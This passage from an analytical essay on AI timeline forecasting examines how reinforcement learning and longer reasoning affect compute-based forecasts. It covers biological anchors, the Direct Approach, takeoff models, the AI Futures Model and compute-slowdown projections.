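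### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer answers useful, and that on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference often costs less than adding RL. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure because the charts behind it have unlabeled axes and few points, and because small details that OpenAI has not published can change a scaling trend.

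The later version of Ord's essay largely answers the complaint about the axes. It reproduces an OpenAI version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms that both compute axes span a factor of 100. The data are still limited, since nearly all the direct evidence comes from one company and one mathematics test.

A stronger objection is that RL methods have improved. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If better methods doubled the slope in OpenAI's charts to 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the RL compute instead of 10,000 times, the same multiple as for inference. The experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows that the slope can change but doesn't establish the slope for frontier models. OpenAI also had little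 reason to economize on RL when it was a small part of training costs.

Epoch AI also thinks the burden of longer answers is temporary, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. That is about fivefold a year, at the bottom of Epoch's range.

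Prices are falling partly because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models reason more concisely, and chips and software improve. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, an answer that initially costs 30 times as much as an ordinary one would fall to the ordinary answer's original price in about one and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow because very small models may never have strong general abilities. It also warns that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other use.

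Falling costs matter mainly for forecasting widespread use, because the first model to reach a capability may still need a very long, expensive attempt.

### A curve with a ceiling

The newer recipe in Epoch's example came from the largest public study of RL scaling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours testing how design choices affect an RL run. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the team measured its average success rate on 1,000 problems left out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

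R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after RL compute C, and R_0 is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model might start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU hours and B = 1. It would score 40% at 2,000 hours, 56% at 20,000 and just under 60% at 200,000. The first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the second adds only 3. With B = 2, the model would almost reach its ceiling by 20,000 hours, but the ceiling would still be 60%.

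Some design choices changed the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates, also raised it considerably. Other choices, such as how the team averaged the loss across answers or how it kept chips busy while the model was writing, mainly changed how quickly a run reached its ceiling. The effects also depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed.

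Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but led to a higher performance ceiling. A short trial can therefore make the worse method look better, and it can understate how much RL helps when a developer allows more inference. Raising the limit on generated text from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the final score, so the return on RL compute depends on how long the model's answers can be during training.

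The base model also mattered. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with one-sixth of the RL compute. No amount of RL with this recipe and data would take the smaller model past its ceiling, so beyond that point RL could not substitute for pretraining. A straight line like Ord's does not show this limit.

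### How far the curves extrapolate

ScaleRL made the results of RL runs fairly predictable as compute doubled or nearly tripled. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a run on the smaller model, and it closely matched the rest of the run, up to 100,000 hours. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

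The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. For the 100,000-hour run, the S-shaped fit put the ceiling at 0.645, close to where the run flattened. A power law fitted to the same early data put it at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74.

Many RL runs end too early for the data to show a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, and finds that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the observed part of a run about as well as an S-curve. In mathematics, both curves stayed accurate when extrapolated to about twice the compute they were fitted on, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Forecasting the effect of 100 or 1,000 times more RL means extrapolating much further than either study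 tested. At that distance the two curves give very different predictions, because the S-curve levels off and the line keeps rising.

These studies hold the model and the training problems fixed and predict the rest of a run from its beginning. Forecasters usually have to predict runs on base models that do not exist yet. The chess law from Shen and colleagues comes closer to that task, but for models trained with thousands of times less compute than frontier models.

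### The forecast that RL would catch up with pretraining

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the fastest growth in RL compute would soon end. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and said it used ten times as much training compute, which almost certainly meant compute for reasoning training. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the size of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow no faster than total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

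At tenfold every four months, RL compute grows 1,000-fold a year, while total training compute grows fourfold. The gap between them therefore shrinks 250-fold a year, and RL compute starting at 1% of the frontier total would catch up in about ten months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, so another tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four. On Ord's reading of the charts, each further 15 points on a test like AIME would then take five times as long, unless methods improved.

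Epoch AI listed other reasons why growth might slow. Developers could run out of suitable problems, RL might not carry over to work that is hard to check, and the experiments behind a run might cost more than the run itself. It also acknowledged that better data and methods could keep progress fast after compute growth slowed.

The forecast came true early for at least one developer. In July 2025, two months later, xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in which RL compute was about equal to pretraining compute. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were close. None of the three has published the figures needed to check this.

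### RL's share of training compute in 2026

No reliable figure exists for RL's share of the training compute of a leading general-purpose model in 2026. The available estimates cover different things, and most come from outside the companies that develop these models.

| Model or developer | RL compute compared with pretraining | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's calculation from published training details |
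| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Epoch AI's calculation from published GPU hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | GPU hours that DeepSeek published |
| o1 (OpenAI) | probably under 10% | Epoch AI's guess |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | xAI's launch chart |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | over 100% | Cursor's statement, reported second-hand |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined, late 2026 | about 800% | An analyst firm's estimate for all of the companies' work |

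The shares for the Microsoft and Nvidia models are low partly because both first trained on reasoning written by other companies' models. The source for Composer 1.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, is a marketing blog, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Even if the report is accurate, a specialist coding model may divide its compute very differently from a general one.

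The last row comes from a SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduces. SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. The shift is so large that even sizable errors in the estimate probably wouldn't change the overall trend. It also fits the view of SemiAnalysis's Kourabi and Patel (2026) that recent gains have come mainly from more RL compute. But the estimate covers experiments and abandoned runs as well as released models. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending. A company could therefore use most of its compute for RL even if its latest model used more compute for pretraining than for RL.

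RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in GPU hours or operations. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips do 5% to 20% of their peak work during RL and 15% to 35% during pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer that splits its GPU hours equally between the two does twice as many operations in pretraining as in RL. Counting only attempts and updates would also leave out some of RL's computation. Lambert mentions the use of language models to grade answers and the monitoring of models' reasoning, which OpenAI says uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

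Outside estimates of RL compute can be far off, as with DeepSeek's models. In May 2025, Epoch AI used an estimate that the RL for R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens and took about 20% as much compute as pretraining. It later applied the same share to R1-Zero. DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero gives 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Even at an average of 32,000 tokens per attempt, that is only 170 billion tokens. Khatri and colleagues give a share of 3.75% based on GPU hours, about a fifth of the earlier estimate, and the share by operations is probably lower still. An error of this size has a limited effect on the May 2025 forecast, since at the assumed rates a starting point ten times lower delays the crossing by only five months.

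In chess, Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute for RL was 20% to 28%, but nobody has published a comparable result for frontier language models.

### Faster progress in pretraining

Pretraining could still be improving even if RL took a rising share of compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* publicly showed for the first time how the pretraining loss of its base models had changed since GPT-3.5. On a fixed set of held-out text, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8.

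Most of that fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's base model scored about the same as GPT-4's, which came almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

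This supports the claim that most of the improvement in those years did not show up in loss, though the evidence is limited. The text came from OpenAI's own codebase, the sample was small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period. According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement.

If the acceleration is real, forecasters cannot credit all of 2026's gains to RL. Better base models may also raise the maximum performance RL can reach, as Scout did in the ScaleRL experiments. Ord concluded in 2025 that longer inference was the only form of compute scaling left, partly because growth in pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's figures suggest that pretraining is contributing again, whether through more compute or better methods.

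## What timeline models assumed before reasoning models

Forecasters before o1 could not measure what RL would add, but they had to assume something about training after pretraining and about the compute used to run a model. Biological anchors compares AI with the human brain and does not use pretraining loss, while the Direct Approach depends entirely on it. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE start from a compute requirement and add the effects of AI speeding up AI research. Reasoning models therefore affect each forecast at a different point.

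### Biological anchors and the effective horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, 65% of her weight went to hypotheses in which such a model resembles a neural network that does about as much computation as the brain. Her central guess was 10^16 operations per second of thought at human speed and 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training requirement was then

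Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of experience the model must process, on average, before it is possible to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse.

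In next-token prediction, every token provides feedback, so H can be as short as about a second. If the reward arrives only after an hour of work, H may be an hour. H can also be shorter than the task. Cotra notes that OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a typical game takes about 20.

Her example of a long horizon is a model that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person can. She assumes 3 billion parameters, 10^11 operations per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. The number of data points is

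1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

and each lasts 3,600 subjective seconds, so training takes 6.5 × 10^10 × 3,600 × 10^11 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 operations. At her price of 10^17 operations per dollar, that costs about $230 million. If feedback came every second, the same model would need 6.5 × 10^21 operations and cost about $65,000. The longer horizon makes training 3,600 times as expensive without making the model any larger.

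For transformative AI, Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

| Hypothesis | Median horizon | Median training requirement (operations) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 10^38 | 20% |

She argued for the longest horizons because she thought transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution may have selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so a developer might need equally long trials to tell which of two models learns better.

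Cotra's effective horizon, which concerns how much compute training takes, is easy to confuse with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a finished model can complete. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon* traces discussion of AI horizons back to Cotra.

### RL on top of a pretrained model

Biological anchors therefore already assumed that delayed rewards would make training take more compute. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative later described much the same problem in bits per token. To automate customer service calls, Cotra suggested pretraining a model on internet text, fine-tuning it on transcripts, and then using RL with human ratings, so she did not assume that developers would train a model from scratch on delayed rewards. For code, she suggested rewarding a model when its programs ran without errors and passed their tests, which is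 close to how developers later trained reasoning models.

The formula has only one H, so a forecaster has to average over pretraining and RL. Cotra described three ways the average might come out:

- Next-token prediction does nearly all the work, and the model then needs very little fine-tuning for longer tasks. The average horizon stays short.
- Some fixed share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to come from long tasks. If 1% of the data points last a year each, the average is at least 3.7 days, and the long tasks account for nearly all the compute.
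- Each longer timescale needs less data than the one before. If 80% of the remaining data goes to each timescale in turn, starting with the shortest, the average is about 15 minutes. If only 20% does, it is 4.4 years.

She began her research favoring the view that long tasks would dominate, and ended it very unsure. In *How do scaling laws work for fine tuning*, a LessWrong discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that pretraining could greatly reduce the compute needed for later training. Each fine-tuning example takes as much compute to process as a pretraining example, but he thought a pretrained model might need only a thousandth as many.

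DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a rough test. With Cotra's example values for K and α, a model with 671 billion parameters needs about 5 trillion data points. If each data point had to be a complete attempt at a problem, DeepSeek would have needed almost a million times the 5.3 million attempts it used. The tokens in those attempts added at most about 1% to the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining. If each pretraining token and each attempt counts as one data point, the average horizon was about 1.01 tokens.

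The formula applies to RL on a pretrained model only if H is an average over both pretraining and RL. Using the length of an RL task as H for the whole run would greatly overstate the training compute. Evidence from competition mathematics supports Cotra's suggestion that most of the learning could come from next-token prediction.

R1-Zero is much weaker evidence about the abilities that led her to consider long horizons, because it learned to solve problems of a familiar kind and was not trained to master a new profession over several months. Longer attempts could also make RL use more compute than pretraining. If 5.3 million attempts took a million tokens each, they would total 5.3 trillion tokens, about a third of R1-Zero's pretraining data. At 10 million tokens each, RL would process 3.6 times as many tokens as pretraining.

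*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that forecasters cannot use horizon length, H, in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI. H is hard to measure accurately, and the formula leaves out the compute saved by methods such as curriculum learning, which starts a model on easier problems. In Zhang and colleagues' RL experiments, for example, practice on word problems of medium length also improved results on longer ones.

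### Longer reasoning in biological anchors

Cotra also anticipated something like a reasoning model. She suggested that developers might train a model to do short steps of explicit reasoning, combine many steps in a long chain or a tree search to make a complex decision, and then train the model to imitate the result directly. In her framework, this would shorten the effective horizon, because the model would learn each step separately, without needing the outcome of the whole decision first.

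But the formula has no term for the compute spent on reasoning after training. It estimates the compute needed to train a model of a given size, and that size comes from a comparison with the brain. If longer reasoning let a smaller model do the same work, training could take much less compute. Cotra assumes that F grows in proportion to P, so with α = 0.8 training compute grows as P^1.8. A model a tenth of the size would need about 63 times less training compute at the same horizon. Biological anchors offers no way to estimate how much smaller the model could be, or how much more compute each task would then need.

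A forecaster could instead count reasoning training as algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute requirement over time. Epoch AI reports that Cotra expected efficiency to double every two to three years. Epoch's central estimate for early reasoning models is a compute-equivalent gain of 10, which is 3.3 doublings, or seven to ten years of progress at her rate. She underestimated more than reasoning models, since Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that both her forecast and Davidson's set yearly growth in effective compute too low.

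Biological anchors never used a link between loss and capability, so none of this undermines one. Reasoning models mainly add evidence about H and show that algorithmic progress is faster than expected. Both make the forecast earlier.

### The Direct Approach

The Direct Approach depends more on the link between pretraining loss and capability. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) explained what a given loss means in practice by imagining a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model predicts human text, the more the judge has to read to decide.

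In the Chinchilla law, E is the loss of an ideal predictor, so L − E measures how far the model falls short. It is also the average evidence, in nats per token, that a human-written text gives an ideal judge, one who knows exactly how likely each token is under both the model and the human source. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats. Allowing for the one case in ten in which the judge reaches the wrong verdict, the average is 0.8 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76 nats. The expected length of text is therefore

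k ≈ S × 1.76 / (L − E)

The slowdown factor, S, is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge. Nobody had measured it. Epoch AI polled its own staff and used the median estimate of 53.

With the published constants, Chinchilla's L − E, the gap between its loss and the irreducible loss, is about 0.246 nats. An ideal judge would therefore need about 7 tokens to tell its text from human writing, and a human judge about 380, roughly the length of a short blog post. As a guide to how long a transformative AI's text would need to pass as human, Epoch AI used the length of an average scientific paper, which it estimated at about 5,600 tokens. To keep a human judge unsure for that long, L − E has to fall to about 0.017. Under the published constants, training such a model would take about 2 × 10^31 operations with the best split between parameters and data, about 40,000 times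 the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

This figure is very sensitive to its inputs. With the published constants, doubling the required length multiplies the compute by about 90. The constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted in 2024 lower the requirement roughly a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10^29. That change is larger than Epoch's central estimate of the gain from early reasoning training. Convergence Analysis tested the method in 2024 and found that what it saw as reasonable changes to the slowdown factor and the required length could delay the median forecast by a few decades.

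### Why imitation gives an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if an expert cannot tell its work from theirs. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs to see an average of 250 moves to distinguish a program from another grandmaster. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, or better. The compute used to train it is therefore an upper bound on the training compute needed for grandmaster play.

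Convincing imitation is sufficient for competence but not necessary. As they point out, a program can play Go extremely well in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's. A developer might therefore find a route to competence that requires fewer resources. For this reason, Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold, among other conditions. Convergence Analysis adds that AI could also transform society without automating science.

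Epoch AI tried to turn the bound into a central forecast. It thought the bound was unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, provided that models trained to predict the next token remained the main approach. It therefore moved every estimate toward 10^25 operations, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by keeping five-sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. For example, 10^32 is seven orders of magnitude above 10^25, and becomes 10^30. With projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the interactive model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029. (Epoch AI cautioned that these outputs were not its authors' overall views.)

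RL is the kind of route they had in mind, one that needs less compute. It rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble human writing. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read, so a judge could probably have quickly identified them as machine-written, and its score in the imitation game might have fallen as its mathematics improved.

The upper bound still holds. A model with a loss low enough to imitate scientists over whole papers would still have the capability, whatever other models had achieved by then. But RL makes the bound less useful for predicting a date, because the actual requirement may be far below it. Epoch AI's adjustment allows for a hundredfold gap when the bound is 10^32 and a tenfold gap when it is about 3 × 10^28. Those allowances would cover a compute-equivalent gain of 10. However, the five-sevenths figure was a judgment about unknown shortcuts and does not depend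 on how much RL a developer uses. If the gain from RL grows with the size of the base model, the gap will grow as well.

Inference compute loosens the bound further. A published paper follows failed experiments and discarded drafts, and a model that imitates the finished text token by token cannot do most of that work. If the model can reason at length, check its results and revise, it may produce a paper of the same quality at a higher loss. The formula for k cannot account for this because it depends on the loss and the judge but not on the compute used for each answer.

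Forecasters also have to decide where to count RL. The Direct Approach includes a separate projection of algorithmic progress, which could cover gains from RL. But Epoch based the rate on progress in computer vision and adjusted it using another staff poll, so the projection contains no estimate of RL's contribution.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Takeoff models describe what happens as AI begins to do the work of improving AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the two best-known, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025), as extensions of biological anchors. Both took their training requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Cotra's method, then split AI research into many tasks and modeled how automating those tasks would bring the date forward. GATE appeared after o1, but its link from compute to capability predates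 reasoning models.

In both, a given level of automation requires a given amount of effective compute, and better software multiplies the compute that developers have. Post-training can be counted as part of that multiplier. If effective compute grows 8-fold a year, a one-time 10-fold gain from post-training brings any threshold forward by about 1.1 years (ln 10/ln 8). The full effect in a takeoff model should be somewhat larger, because AI that automates research sooner also improves software and hardware sooner.

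The compute requirement came from Cotra's method, so it may already include a large allowance for delayed rewards. A forecaster could account for reasoning models by choosing a shorter horizon, which lowers the requirement, or by raising the software multiplier. Doing both for the same improvement would count it twice.

The multiplier also leaves out the cost of running the models. This matters more in a takeoff model than in a simple forecast of when AGI arrives, because the speed of automated research depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. Suppose reasoning training lets developers automate a research task with a tenth of the training compute, but each task takes 30 times as many tokens. Chips that could have run 300,000 AI researchers of the same size can now run 10,000. A forecaster who enters only the tenfold training gain will predict earlier automation but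 still count 300,000 researchers, and so will overstate how much they speed up progress. Falling inference prices would shrink the error over time.

GATE can more easily avoid this error because it keeps training compute and inference compute separate, but it still needs an exchange rate between them. If a fixed rate gave inference too much weight, a weak model could automate almost anything by running for long enough. Results from Snell and colleagues suggest that the rate would have to vary with task difficulty and limit how much inference can substitute for training.

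## How timeline models since 2025 account for the new routes

Newer timeline models start from the measured performance of finished AI systems, so forecasters don't have to choose an exchange rate. They take the time horizon of each new system, fit a trend, and estimate how much more effective compute it would take to reach a milestone. RL and longer reasoning have lengthened time horizons, so the trend already includes their past effects. But the trend doesn't show how much each contributed, and forecasters who extend it assume that the combined gains from all sources will continue at the same rate.

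### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed of these forecasts is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding work at a leading AI company. Automated coders must be as productive as the company's human programmers would be without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's compute.

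The calculation has four steps, which repeat as the forecast moves forward in time:

1. Project the leading company's stock of compute, and divide it in fixed shares among training, experiments and running automated coders.
2. Calculate software efficiency, S, which rises with research effort.
3. Multiply training compute by S to get effective compute.
4. Use effective compute to estimate the share of coding tasks that AI can do. Automated coding makes experiments faster, which increases research effort in step 2.

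The equation for the second step is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

R is research effort, which depends on how many experiments the company can run and how well it chooses them. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β. If β is above zero, research effort must keep rising to hold that rate steady, because ideas get harder to find.

The forecasters also need to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Biological anchors based its requirement on the brain, but the AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizons on software tasks. It takes the trend in horizon by release date, replaces each date with the effective compute it estimates for that date, and extends the curve until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. At first, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, set the required horizon at 3 years with 80% reliability. His colleague Eli Lifland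 set it at about 125 years.

Suppose that effective compute has grown tenfold a year while the horizon doubled every four months. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then goes with three doublings. If an automated coder is nine doublings away, it needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which takes three years at the same rate. (These numbers are invented.)

The real calculation also allows for doublings that get easier. The forecasters expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon would have to become infinite at a finite date. Suppose the horizon is now one hour, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. The horizon would then reach one working year after 11 doublings, which take about 3.1 years, compared with 5.0 years if every doubling took 5.5 months. Reaching 125 working years would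 take 3.9 years instead of 8.2.

A small change in that 90% can therefore affect the forecast more than most of the evidence about compute. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has 8.

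### How RL and inference enter the calibration

The AI Futures Model includes spending on RL runs in training compute and better RL methods in software efficiency. It has no separate input for RL compute or for inference compute per task. Longer reasoning affects the predicted date of the automated coder only through the time horizons that METR measures.

The AI Futures Project defines effective compute as the training compute needed to match a system using today's whole training process, including RL. This definition avoids some of the problems with compute-equivalent gains, because forecasters don't have to imagine a pretraining run that matches a reasoning model. But it requires them to treat pretraining and RL as one package, whose parts either grow together or can replace one another.

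Estimates of past software progress may also leave RL out. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes that informed an update to the AI 2027 forecast, includes an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency improved 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI based the estimate on how well language models predict two standard text collections, so it measures progress in pretraining loss.

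A forecast that leaves RL out of the growth rate still includes RL's effect. In the invented example, suppose RL accounts for a factor of 2 in the tenfold yearly growth, and the forecaster counts only the other factor of 5. The horizon still doubles three times a year, so each fivefold increase now appears to bring three doublings. Nine doublings then require a 125-fold increase, which at fivefold a year again takes three years. The forecast is the same because both calculations extend the same trend in horizons.

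### One-time growth in RL compute

Forecasters who extrapolate the trend will predict too early a date if part of the growth came from a source that cannot keep growing. In the same invented example, effective compute grows tenfold a year, including a factor of 2 from developers expanding RL from a very small base. If that expansion stops now, growth falls to fivefold a year, and reaching 1,000 times today's effective compute takes ln 1,000/ln 5 ≈ 4.3 years instead of 3. If the expansion lasts one more year, it takes about 3.9 years.

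Rising spending per task can cause a similar error. If developers lengthen horizons partly by letting AI systems use more tokens, the trend can continue only while someone will pay for the tokens. An AI that completes a month-long project but costs more than a programmer's monthly wage has a longer horizon, but few companies would replace programmers with it.

Kokotajlo raised the RL objection himself when the model came out. He thought a rapid expansion of RL very plausibly explained why horizons had grown faster since 2024, partly because progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time. He expected growth to fall back toward its long-run average as RL came to take up most of training compute.

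In the version of his forecast with steady exponential growth and his other parameters unchanged, the automated coder arrived in 2034. It arrived in 2030 when he assumed that the faster pace that seemed to characterize the RL era, a doubling time of about four months, would last.

### The forecasters' replies

In an online discussion of the model, a commenter argued that AI progress might have sped up only temporarily, because developers were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. One of the forecasters, apparently Lifland, replied that uncertainty about the present doubling time already covers this. His median of 5.5 months allowed for some slowing from the recent trend.

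He also pointed to the cost limit in the definition of the automated coder. If AI could do all the coding in 2031 but only at enormous expense, and became affordable in 2035, the automated coder would arrive in 2035. This is a good answer to the worry that the milestone might describe something nobody could afford. But METR's trend does not hold spending per task constant, so forecasters have to allow for the difference by requiring a longer horizon or assuming a slower doubling time.

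The same forecaster thought that a large majority of the relevant gains had not come from inference scaling, and said he would assume a slower doubling time if he believed otherwise. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levels off at a horizon of about 10 minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 exceeds two hours, so no practical amount of extra inference would let GPT-4o catch up on a two-hour task. He added that Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5, released about two months earlier, to reach high scores on software repairs. Each token cost at most 1.7 times as much, so the cost of reaching those scores fell at least threefold.

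The GPT-4o comparison is strong evidence that longer answers alone could not have produced GPT-5's horizon. It doesn't show how well GPT-5 would do with short answers, so how much of the gain requires continued spending is still unknown. It also doesn't resolve the objection about RL, which could account for much of the difference between the two models. His only allowance for that objection was the slower doubling time, which the AI Futures Project shortened a few months later.

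### Compute slowdowns

A different approach ties the growth of time horizons directly to spending on research and training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and X is the compute used for experiments. The function F turns effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. The second equation resembles the AI Futures Project's equation for software efficiency, but experiment compute replaces research effort.

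If experiment compute grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Effective compute then grows at the rate of training compute plus λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research and development (R&D) compute, so that both grow at the same rate as the total. This gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

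where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. They estimate γ at about 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.89. Tenfold growth in R&D compute would then lengthen the horizon by 10^0.89, or nearly eightfold. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth.

The forecast's measure of compute covers OpenAI's spending on training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, estimated from tax filings and Epoch AI's data and converted into operations. It excludes the compute OpenAI uses to serve customers. RL runs fall within the total, but the equations have no separate term for them or for how long a model reasons on each task. If longer reasoning lengthened horizons over those years, the forecast counts the gain as an effect of growth in R&D compute.

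The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and then slows. The month-long horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on that trend.

A slowdown delays more distant milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. If growth halves after three years, a target that was five years away takes 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 years, and one that was ten years away takes 3 + 7 × 2 = 17 years.

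Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families to test the assumption that γ is constant. Horizon plotted against training compute was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A fit that used one slope for every family and benchmark, but let the intercepts differ, explained about 91% of the variation. The team then used the Chinchilla law to predict each model's pretraining loss and replaced its training compute with the minimum needed to reach that loss, which raised the share explained to about 95%. The old link from compute through loss to capability still worked well for these models.

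But these models do not reason at length, so the test mainly concerns pretraining. The forecast depends on the combined return on all R&D compute staying constant while developers shift compute from pretraining to RL. If RL compute has a lower return after the early gains, horizon growth could slow even while total compute keeps growing at the old rate.

The fit also flattened slightly at the top, which suggests that returns to compute may diminish. When the team allowed for this, the delay to a week-long horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. Treating human researchers as an input to research alongside compute affected the delay much less, since halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

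The same framework puts algorithmic progress, including post-training, at about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval, about 2-fold to 37-fold, is too wide to show how much RL added to the progress researchers measure from text prediction.

The two approaches also treat research done by AI differently. In the AI Futures Model, automated research speeds up software progress, and in some simulations progress accelerates without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such acceleration and say their forecast holds only until it begins.

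### Shorter forecasts in early 2026

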